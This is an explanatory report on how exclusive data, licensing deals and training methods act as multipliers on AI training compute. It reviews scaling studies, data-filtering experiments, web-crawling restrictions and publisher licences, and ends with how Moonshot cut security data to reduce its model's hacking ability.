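# Proprietary data, user feedback and training environments as multipliers on AI training compute

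## What does it mean to say that data multiplies compute?

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by processing vast amounts of text and practice exercises on specialised chips. Researchers measure this work in arithmetic operations (FLOP) and call a model's total its training compute. Models with more training compute have generally been more able, and chips are easier to count than ability is to measure, so analysts often treat a developer's share of the world's AI hardware as a proxy for its share of AI capability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, reasons this way in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), where he argues that the balance of power between the United States and China depends on whether China can obtain millions of chips.

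The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates have wide ranges, such as 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind. Ranking companies by the compute they own gives a different order, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The five biggest users are "not necessarily the leaders in model quality", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

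Part of the mismatch exists because developers use only some of their hardware for training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. But the mismatch persists when we compare the training compute of individual models. GPT-5 was better than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI very likely trained it on less compute, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single scale of ability and places GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap about as large as the best models cover in a year. xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5, scored 2.51 on the same scale. An Epoch AI newsletter post on software progress estimates that it used about five times as much training compute as GPT-5. Better data or better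 training methods could explain such gaps, and comparisons between finished products cannot separate the two.

### From compute to ability

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of words and learns to predict each next fragment of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct continuations more probable. This takes roughly six FLOP of compute per weight for each fragment, so training a model with 13 billion weights on a trillion fragments uses about 8 × 10²² FLOP.

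Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program or solving an equation. A grader, which may be an automatic test, a written rubric or another model, scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many developers also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small, carefully chosen set of examples. Engineers use the term post-training for everything that follows pre-training.

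Epoch AI estimates that post-training used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training for most models before September 2024, when developers found ways to use RL at scale to produce "reasoning" models that work through a problem before they answer. The new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance, though that figure is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the test. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has also grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, this change coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the turn to RL.

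Researchers call the relation between compute and ability the scaling curve. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a roughly constant amount of ability. In Amodei's invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. RL has its own curve, and in early 2025 developers were still near the bottom of it, where raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought very large gains.

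### The compute multiplier

Better data or a better method moves the scaling curve, so that a developer reaches a given ability with less compute. The compute multiplier, written m, measures the size of that move: it is the number of times more compute a rival without the improvement would need to reach the same ability. Effective compute, E, is training compute times the multiplier:

E = m × C

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10²⁶ FLOP, and it matches the scores that other developers reach only with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The multiplier is 3, and the model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A competitor with more chips that trains on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with ordinary data and methods still ends up with a weaker model.

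If a model's score equals a + b × log₁₀(C), where C is training compute and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds, then multiplying C by m raises the score by b × log₁₀(m). On Amodei's invented curve, b is 20, so a multiplier of 3 adds about 9.5 percentage points. Conversely, an observed gain of Δ points corresponds to a multiplier of m = 10^(Δ/b).

Amodei, who also uses the term, says that every leading developer regularly finds multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He works at one of those companies and gives no measurements. He also measures multipliers in dollars, so a cheaper way of running the same arithmetic counts, though it would not count as a multiplier on FLOP.

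The multiplier between two real developers reflects every difference between them, and only an ablation, an experiment that changes nothing but the data, isolates the part due to data. The multiplier also depends on whose compute is counted. When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a practice known as distillation, the small model looks very efficient because the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The Epoch AI post points out that this gain does not carry over to the most capable models, since a developer whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation from it to reach higher ability with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

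### Different improvements in one currency

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed improvements as compute so that they could compare techniques tested on quite different benchmarks. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a quiz, for example, aren't comparable. They measured the score of a model trained with compute C, measured its score again with the improvement added, and estimated the compute C′ that the unimproved model would need to match the higher score. They called the ratio C′/C the compute-equivalent gain, which is the same quantity as m.

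The estimates come from published results, with no new experiments, and are often only lower bounds. For example, OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 system, learned to answer questions with a web browser by imitating recorded human demonstrations. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved its answers more than increasing the model's size from 13 billion to 175 billion weights, so the extra demonstrations were worth about 13 times more training compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.01% of the compute of pre-training.

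Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of pre-training compute. Epoch AI's summary of the study condenses this to gains worth 5 to 20 times more compute at under 1% of the cost. The survey covered prompting tricks and software tools as well as data. The entries that concern data are these:

| Data added after pre-training | Where tested | Gain (multiple of training compute) | Compute cost (share of pre-training) |
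|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully cleaned science and mathematics papers | Harder tests (MATH, OCWCourses) | over 67 | about 10% |
| The same papers | Easier tests (GSM8K, MMLU-STEM) | about 5 | about 10% |
| Detailed explanations from a larger model | A range of benchmarks | about 10 | about 2.5% |
| Coding puzzles that a model wrote and a program checked | A coding benchmark | over 22 | about 0.04% |
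| Human demonstrations and comparisons of answers | Human raters' preferences | over 3,900 | about 0.3% |
| The same demonstrations and comparisons | Many standard language benchmarks | none | about 0.3% |

Two of these four kinds of data cost more than the headline 1%. The figure of 3,900 is the least reliable, because the training directly optimised the raters' preferences. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, partly because the inventors of a technique tend to publish favourable comparisons.

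The cost column also leaves out human labour, which for data is often the larger expense. In one mathematics experiment in the survey, people marked each step of a model's reasoning as right or wrong. This was worth about 8 times more compute and took only 0.001% of the pre-training compute, but it required 800,000 labels, which would take more than a thousand hours even at five seconds each. Davidson and colleagues concluded from the low compute costs that a wide range of actors could extend the abilities of leading models. That follows for a technique that anyone can copy, but not for data that only one developer holds, however little compute it takes to use.

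### Which data, and at which stage

Three kinds of data may give a developer such an advantage. Exclusive sources, such as a private archive, a licensed collection or commissioned work by experts, are used mostly in pre-training and fine-tuning. User logs record what people asked a deployed model, what it did and how they responded. They can supply fine-tuning examples and shape the graders used in RL, much as the paid comparisons in the table did. Training environments are the simulated settings, with their tools and files, in which a model attempts RL tasks, and they determine what it can practise. The kinds overlap, because a company can turn its user logs into tasks and keep its environments private.

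Improvements at one stage of training also affect the next. RL needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, since a model that always fails gives the training procedure nothing to reinforce. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that workable RL was substantially a data breakthrough, because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Once RL works, the supply of practice material becomes a limit. Epoch AI lists the time needed to design and collect high-quality post-training data among the reasons OpenAI did not push GPT-5's compute further.

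### Why m is not a single number

In the formula m = 10^(Δ/b), the multiplier depends on b, the number of points a test score rises with each tenfold increase in compute. A gain of 9.5 points implies a multiplier of 3 on a test where b is 20, but about 80 on a test where b is 5. A huge multiplier may therefore mean only that extra compute does little to raise scores on that test. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with the cleaned science papers. When they fitted a straight scaling curve, they got a multiplier of 1,700 on MATH, which they considered implausible, and 5 on the school-level problems of GSM8K. The two estimates also start from models of different sizes, so the difference between them reflects scale as well as the choice of test.

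The multiplier depends on scale when an improvement changes the slope of the curve as well as its position. Imagine that ordinary data yields 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, better data yields 25, and the two curves meet at 10²⁴ FLOP. The better data then has a multiplier of 1.8 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 3.2 at 10²⁶. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the multiplier as a function of compute. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a looser accuracy target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. They extrapolate to a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, and conclude that large developers have gained more from such advances than small ones.

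Whether data behaves in the same way is uncertain, because their experiments did not vary the data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured a twelvefold gain from better public text in small models. They suspect that the gain may shrink in large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. Small trials can also miss useful techniques. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes some that bring little or no benefit in small models and become valuable only in large ones.

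Multipliers also cannot simply be multiplied together. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7, but the improvements together delivered only 7.9. A developer with exclusive text worth a factor of 2 and training environments worth a factor of 3 should not expect a factor of 6. A multiplier also depends on what it is measured against. In the same study, the gain from one refinement of the Transformer grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM and stays fixed at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. For questions about market power, the relevant comparison is with what rivals can train on now, so a developer's multiplier falls when rivals obtain equivalent data, even if its own model has not changed.

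Domain is the other large source of variation. Ho and colleagues looked for benchmarks where their single scale of ability predicted scores badly. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Given this pattern, a multiplier estimated for Anthropic on code would overstate its advantage elsewhere. Amodei likewise calls the single curve "a crude average", though in a passage praising his own company's coding model.

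In some domains the multiplier has no meaningful value. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) distinguishes data that adds more or better examples of a familiar skill from data that covers a skill missing from the existing collection. Its example of the second kind is a record of an expert building a financial model step by step, where earlier data showed only finished models. If rivals lack any such record, spending more compute on the data they have may never close the gap, in which case the C′ in Davidson's calculation does not exist. Comparing success rates on the task directly is then more informative.

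## How much of the progress in pre-training came from better data?

Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" to mean all AI progress that extra compute cannot explain. This includes improvements in training text as well as better network designs and training procedures. Millidge argued in August 2025 that a large part of this progress comes from better data.

His main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have almost the same design and training procedure, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes most of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. It includes huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages with little filtering. He bases this on his experience in the field, and the two models differ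 in more than their data. Millidge suggested a cleaner test, which would hold compute fixed and train both a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on 2022 data and on 2025 data.

### Old recipes on new text

In 2026, Patel and Han ran a small experiment of this kind, covering only pre-training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (a network design and its training settings) and one public text corpus. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), all from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, described in *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), has about a trillion English tokens that automatic classifiers picked out of a much larger web scrape.

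Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipe and corpus at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the best one, because the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. At the top budget, the common rule of twenty tokens per weight gives a model with about 300 million weights trained on about 6 billion tokens. Training a model with 13 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 8,000 times as much compute.

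They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy English benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not use loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data.

The baseline is the OLMES score that the old corpus reached at 10¹⁹ FLOP. A new corpus's multiplier is 10¹⁹ FLOP divided by the least compute it needs to match that score. If it needs 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, its multiplier is 12. The same procedure works for a new recipe, or for changing the corpus and recipe together.

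| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Multiplier per year (one standard deviation) | Multiplier over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 12.0 |
| Recipe | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | about 15 |

Patel and Han's headline is that data brought 3.24 times more compute efficiency than model improvements, which is the 12.0x gain from data divided by the 3.7x gain from model improvements. Because multipliers compound, comparing their logarithms is more natural, and on that scale data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

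### Why 12 and 3.7 do not make 44

If the two gains were independent, changing both the corpus and the recipe would give a factor of about 44, but the measured factor is about 15. Yet Patel and Han found that the gains hardly interact. They trained models with all 49 pairings of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a sum of one number for the recipe and one for the corpus accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

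These results are compatible, because the amount of compute that a point is worth depends on how steep the scaling curve is. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the score when training on old text and 20 points when training on new text. At some budget, the old recipe scores 30 with old text. The new recipe adds 5 points with either text, and the new text adds 20 points with either recipe. The gains therefore add up exactly, and the four combinations score 30, 35, 50 and 55.

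These point gains can be converted into compute multipliers. Training on the new text raises the score by 20 points, and the score then falls 20 points for each tenfold cut in compute, so the new text matches the old score with a tenth of the compute, a multiplier of 10. The new recipe on the old text raises the score by 5 points, and the score falls 10 points for each tenfold cut, which gives a multiplier of 3.2. Together they raise the score by 25 points, and the score falls 20 points for each tenfold cut, so the combined multiplier is 18 rather than 32, the product of the two. The recipe still adds 5 points on the new text, but those points are worth less compute because extra compute raises the score faster there.

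Something like this probably happened in the experiment, though noise may account for some of the shortfall. Patel and Han trained each of the 49 pairings only once, and they had to extrapolate two of the intermediate multipliers. The shortfall also means that the total gain doesn't divide neatly between data and models. If both single multipliers are measured from the 2019 baseline, a developer who adopts the new text first gets a factor of 12 from it and then only 1.25 from the new recipe. One who adopts the new recipe first gets a factor of 3.7 from it and then about 4 from the text.

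### The case for algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues came to a very different view in November 2025, when they tried to explain an estimate that models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their own experiments and extrapolations account for a factor of 3,360, and 88% of that, on a logarithmic scale, comes from two changes whose value grows with compute. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352 at 2023 compute levels. Dividing compute better between model size and training text contributes a factor of 3.7. Until 2022, developers following the standard rule made their models too large and trained them on too little text. DeepMind researchers corrected this with a model called Chinchilla.

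Patel and Han's experiment could not detect either change. GPT-2, their oldest recipe, is already a Transformer, and they chose the best division between weights and text for every combination, so even the old recipes had the benefit of the Chinchilla correction. Their multiplier of 3.7 for recipes therefore leaves out what Gundlach and colleagues consider the most important algorithmic gains. (It matches the Chinchilla figure only by coincidence.)

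Gundlach and colleagues tested no datasets. They found an estimate in earlier research that data contributed a factor of up to 3, but left it out of their total because they judged it too uncertain. Their total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and they list data selection, better tokenizers and errors in their extrapolation among the possible explanations. An earlier version of the paper accounted for 6,930, which left a gap of only 3.2, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much data contributed.

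A deeper problem is that both the 22,000 figure and the attempt to explain it rely on loss on a fixed text, and better data can greatly improve a model's ability without lowering that loss much. A corpus rich in worked mathematics, for instance, may hardly help a model predict Wikipedia articles. One of Gundlach's co-authors, replying to readers online, agreed that the relationship between loss and performance on tasks isn't straightforward, and added that the team doesn't claim to explain improvements in ability more broadly, or claim that data must account for the gap. On this reading, the two studies conflict much less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different changes in different ways.

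Some researchers still strongly favour loss as a measure of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common measure for all developers. Perplexity is loss expressed as, roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. OpenAI has published the perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. Patel and Han's newest recipe and corpus date from 2025, so their experiment does not cover the acceleration. We also cannot tell from OpenAI's series how much of the acceleration comes from data, since successive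 models can differ in compute, recipe and text at once.

### Why the usual estimate is higher

The 22,000 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, compared with 1.57 in Patel and Han's experiment.

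The method is statistical. Ho and colleagues collected 231 models for which they knew the number of weights, the amount of training text, the release date and the loss on one of two old test sets, made of Wikipedia articles and newswire text. They fitted a formula in which loss falls as models and training sets grow:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are fitted constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the release date, so a 2022 model counts as larger than a 2018 model with the same number of weights. The growth rate of these quantities is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

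The difference from 1.57 has several causes. The period Ho studied includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and many of the models are far larger than 300 million weights, so improvements that help only at scale can appear. Patel and Han also gave every recipe the same tokenizer and a short context of 2,048 tokens, which hid any gains in those areas. The choice of metric probably has the opposite effect, because loss on a fixed text tends to miss improvements in data.

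Part of the higher estimate may also be an artefact of models getting bigger. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical case in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and nobody invents anything in between. Ho's method could then record a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those years, although developers had only built bigger models. In principle the formula separates the effect of size from the effect of the date, but the two are hard to tell apart because models grew steadily over the period.

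Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since noted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his formula assumed every laboratory had equally good software on any given date, which is clearly false. He adds that a critic's correction for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

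Ho doubts that either data or a few scale-dependent algorithms can explain all the progress. He objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by algorithms that help only as compute grows. Better data is a more natural explanation, though better post-training methods could also account for the improvement.

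### Filtering the web at larger scale

Most of the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their makers remove page menus and duplicates, then use a classifier to keep the pages that look most useful. A model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP reads fewer tokens than even OpenWebText contains, so the experiment measured the quality of the corpora, and the larger size of the later ones could hardly have affected the results.

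However, a dataset's measured quality depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a corpus from 2020, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, code, patents and parliamentary debates. Models trained on it did much worse on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on a benchmark in law or programming.

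Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, used this dependence to build a filter. They tested it on over 500 models, each trained with up to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, hundreds of times more than Patel and Han used. They measured how closely each of 10 million web pages resembled practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, trained a simple classifier to recognise the pages that scored best, and used it to rank the whole corpus. Models trained on the top 10% needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than models trained on the best existing selections, and 4.7 times less than models trained on unfiltered text.

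The gain over unfiltered text ranged from 10.4 on a school science test to 1.8 on a test of what pronouns refer to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that filtering helps most when a few documents hold the relevant knowledge, and least when the skill comes from ordinary language. But on 39 other benchmarks, the models trained on text filtered for the ten standard tests averaged 44.2, while those trained on an existing general-purpose selection averaged 46.3. Some of Patel and Han's factor of 12 may also reflect a closer fit to the tests rather than a broader gain in ability, because the makers of web corpora usually judge their filters by benchmarks much like those in OLMES.

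Evidence on whether the gain shrinks with scale is mixed. In Mizrahi's experiments small models did best on a strict selection and larger ones on a looser selection. The best share of the text to keep rose from about 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to a projected 30% at 10²³. They fitted a formula to this trend:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is training compute. If the formula is extended far beyond the tested range, F reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where filtering would no longer help. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that another curve may fit better at such scales, but the trend supports Patel and Han's suspicion that large models can tolerate mediocre text.

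The supply of text also affects how much filtering helps. Keeping the top 10% of one of Mizrahi's corpora leaves 630 billion tokens, while developers of large models commonly train on more than 15 trillion. A developer who filters that strictly must therefore repeat the same text many times, which teaches the model less than fresh text does. The old corpora can also be too small. By the rule of twenty tokens per weight, a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP calls for about 18 billion tokens, twice what OpenWebText contains. A larger version of Patel and Han's experiment might therefore find a smaller advantage from filtering and a bigger one from quantity.

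Other recent comparisons at larger scale give modest multipliers. *FLUX* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion weights, trained on data from a new cleaning pipeline, needed 8.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match the score that took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP with a leading public corpus, a multiplier of about 1.5. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, although the study reported a tenfold gain from its own new selection. Multipliers of 1.5 to 3 are consistent with a factor of 12 over six years, because they mostly compare a new filter with the best one already available.

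How long such gains last may depend on what the filter corrects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish data that lets a model reach the same final ability sooner from data that raises the final ability. They argue that better selection can raise final ability only if the ordinary training text differs from the tasks used to judge the model. In one experiment, they trained models with 160 million weights on seven kinds of text and tested them on all seven equally. Sophisticated mixing methods gave an early lead over equal shares, but the lead vanished by the end of training. When the test consisted of a kind of web text that the training mix lacked, the lead lasted, and perplexity ended at 40 to 41, compared with 49 for equal shares.

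The same pattern appeared when they selected mathematical web pages for a model with 1.1 billion weights. Filtering with word problems as the target raised the average score on eight tests from 17.2 to 31.3, but filtering with more web pages of the same sort as the target made almost no difference. Web pages are very different from multiple-choice exams, so this theory gives some reason to expect lasting gains on benchmarks such as OLMES. However, the largest model in the study is tiny by commercial standards.

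A shrinking lead in points does not necessarily mean that the compute multiplier is falling, because as scores level off with more compute, the same saving in compute corresponds to fewer points.

### What the factor of 12 leaves out

Patel and Han acknowledge that they chose one recipe and one corpus to represent each year, and that other choices would give different multipliers. They did not test text from new sources, explanations by human experts or synthetic data, which are central to Millidge's argument. Their result therefore supports his claim that data is important, but only for the filtering of web text. They also stress that better recipes contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they kept training stable across thousands of chips and fit bigger models into memory. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not measure this contribution.

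Pre-training also does not fully determine how good the finished product is. Mizrahi and colleagues did not check whether their gains last after post-training, and Patel and Han note that much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.

The corpora in the experiment were also public. The multiplier of 12 compares the text available in 2025 with the text available in 2019, and any developer could have downloaded either. If two developers both train on the 2025 corpus, neither gains an advantage from data. A company could still get ahead by filtering public pages with a better classifier and keeping the method secret, and Mizrahi's results suggest that this might give it a multiplier of about two until rivals catch up. A data advantage that rivals could not match with better filtering would have to come from text they cannot get.

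## What do exclusive data sources add?

Developers get data that rivals may lack from four main sources. They license archives from publishers and forums. They use data collected elsewhere in their own company, such as social posts, video or code. They buy records of professional work, or pay experts to produce them. Some also gain access to government records, usually by working for the state. The table gives one deal of each kind.

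| Source | Deal | Price | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed archive | Google's licence for Reddit posts and comments, February 2024 | about $60 million a year | No: OpenAI signed a similar deal three months later |
| Data from another business | The developer xAI's takeover of the social network X, March 2025 | $33 billion in shares, for the whole company | Largely: X later barred outsiders from training on its posts |
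| Professional work | OpenAI's hiring of former investment bankers to build financial models, 2025 | $150 an hour, according to Bloomberg | OpenAI could keep the files, but rivals could hire other bankers |
| Government records | A police contract for face recognition in Heilongjiang, China, August 2018 | not given in the study that describes it | Open only to firms with police contracts |

### What a licence buys

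Reddit, a network of public discussion forums, is the best-documented data seller because it publishes accounts as a listed company. Its 2024 stock-market filing lists data licences worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media's *We are in the early stages of monetizing our user base*. Licensing is still a small part of its business. The revenue line that includes it was $140 million in 2025, according to mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, out of total revenue of about $2.2 billion.

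Google said at the time that the licence did not change how it used Reddit pages that anyone could crawl. It could already read much of the text, so it was paying mainly for a steady, well-organised feed and for legal certainty. Reddit told investors in its filing that its content was a foundational part of how many leading language models had been trained. This is a seller's claim about models built before the licences existed, so it suggests that the text is useful but not that it gives any one developer an edge.

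Reddit's archive is small next to the 15 trillion tokens that developers of large models commonly train on. It had more than 25 billion posts and comments by 2026. If each averages 40 tokens, which is only a guess, the total is about a trillion tokens, or 7% of a typical training set. Adding 7% more text of the usual kind would do little, so the archive's value has to come from its subject matter, such as first-hand accounts of products, jobs and illnesses.

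Publishers usually sell the same archive to several developers. The Associated Press licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023, agreed to supply Google with a live feed in 2025, and signed with Anthropic just before the American midterm elections of November 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). News Corp has partnered with both OpenAI and Meta. Meta has also signed a multi-year licence with the magazine publisher Condé Nast (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). A seller has little reason to turn away other customers unless one buyer pays a premium for exclusivity. Reddit may be considering such an offer. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, answered "No comment" when asked about an exclusive deal on a 2026 earnings call (Miami Herald, *Reddit CEO emphasizes platform as critical resource for Google and OpenAI*). Reddit's current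 licences come up for renewal in 2027.

Many licences do not cover training. For example, Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press supplied polling data on election night, which Claude models used to answer questions. Looking up and quoting articles improves the product without changing the model's weights, so a licence for that use does not affect the compute multiplier. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, says that training is becoming less common in them (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Press reports that add up the value of "data deals" therefore overstate how much developers spend on training text.

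### The closing of the open web

Licences matter more as free text becomes harder to collect. Websites use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that each crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) may visit, but compliance is voluntary.

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, checked the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 websites that appear in three widely used public corpora. The sample combined the roughly 4,000 sites that supplied the most text with 10,000 chosen at random, according to *Web Data Increasingly Off Limits*. In the year to April 2024, new restrictions closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, one of the three corpora, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, according to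 FlowingData's *Decline in data for AI bots to scrape* (2024). The Decoder reported that news sites changed fastest, with the completely blocked share of their text rising from 3% to 45% within a year.

A newer figure comes from Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools. Nearly four in ten of the world's top sites now shut out AI crawlers that obey robots.txt, according to Andrews's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*. Zyte counts sites and the Data Provenance Initiative mostly counts text, so we can't tell from the two figures how much more text has become off limits to AI crawlers since 2024.

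Restrictions on web crawling favour developers that crawled the web early, because they keep their copies. Newcomers can get many of the same old pages from Common Crawl, so their larger loss is recent text. Crawlers that ignore robots.txt lose nothing, and companies that own a large platform have data that outsiders can't block them from using. But the restrictions don't always favour the biggest developers, since websites block OpenAI's crawlers most often, followed by Anthropic's and Google's.

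Lawsuits have added financial costs to the restrictions on data. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, any reasonably well-funded developer could buy and scan the same books, which at $20 a copy would cost $10 million before scanning.

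Other disputes have ended in licences. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its suit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 40 news organisations, including The New York Times and The Economist, have joined a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. Common terms would let any developer that pays have the same text, so entering the market would cost more, but no buyer would gain exclusive data.

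In *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, Castro (2026) argues that strict rules on public web data will push AI development towards more permissive countries. He writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants developers to keep access to public data.

### When extra data adds ability

A private archive is most valuable when it covers something a developer's other data lacks, like the step-by-step financial modelling in Forethought's example. A model already trained on millions of news stories gains little from another publisher's articles, except knowledge of recent events.

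Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, may show the effect of a gap in training data. In 2026 it did well on general benchmarks but lagged far behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws. One explanation in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on answers written by Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, but the link to K3's hacking scores is conjecture.

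Moonshot has since provided more direct evidence by removing data. It built its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by adding much more reinforcement learning (RL) to K3. The model got better at hacking as this training increased, although Moonshot had not intended to teach this. The company traced the improvement to security tasks in RL and to security material in the text used for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL. It removed both before the public release but kept the general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

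Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to its security data. The company's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The version with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

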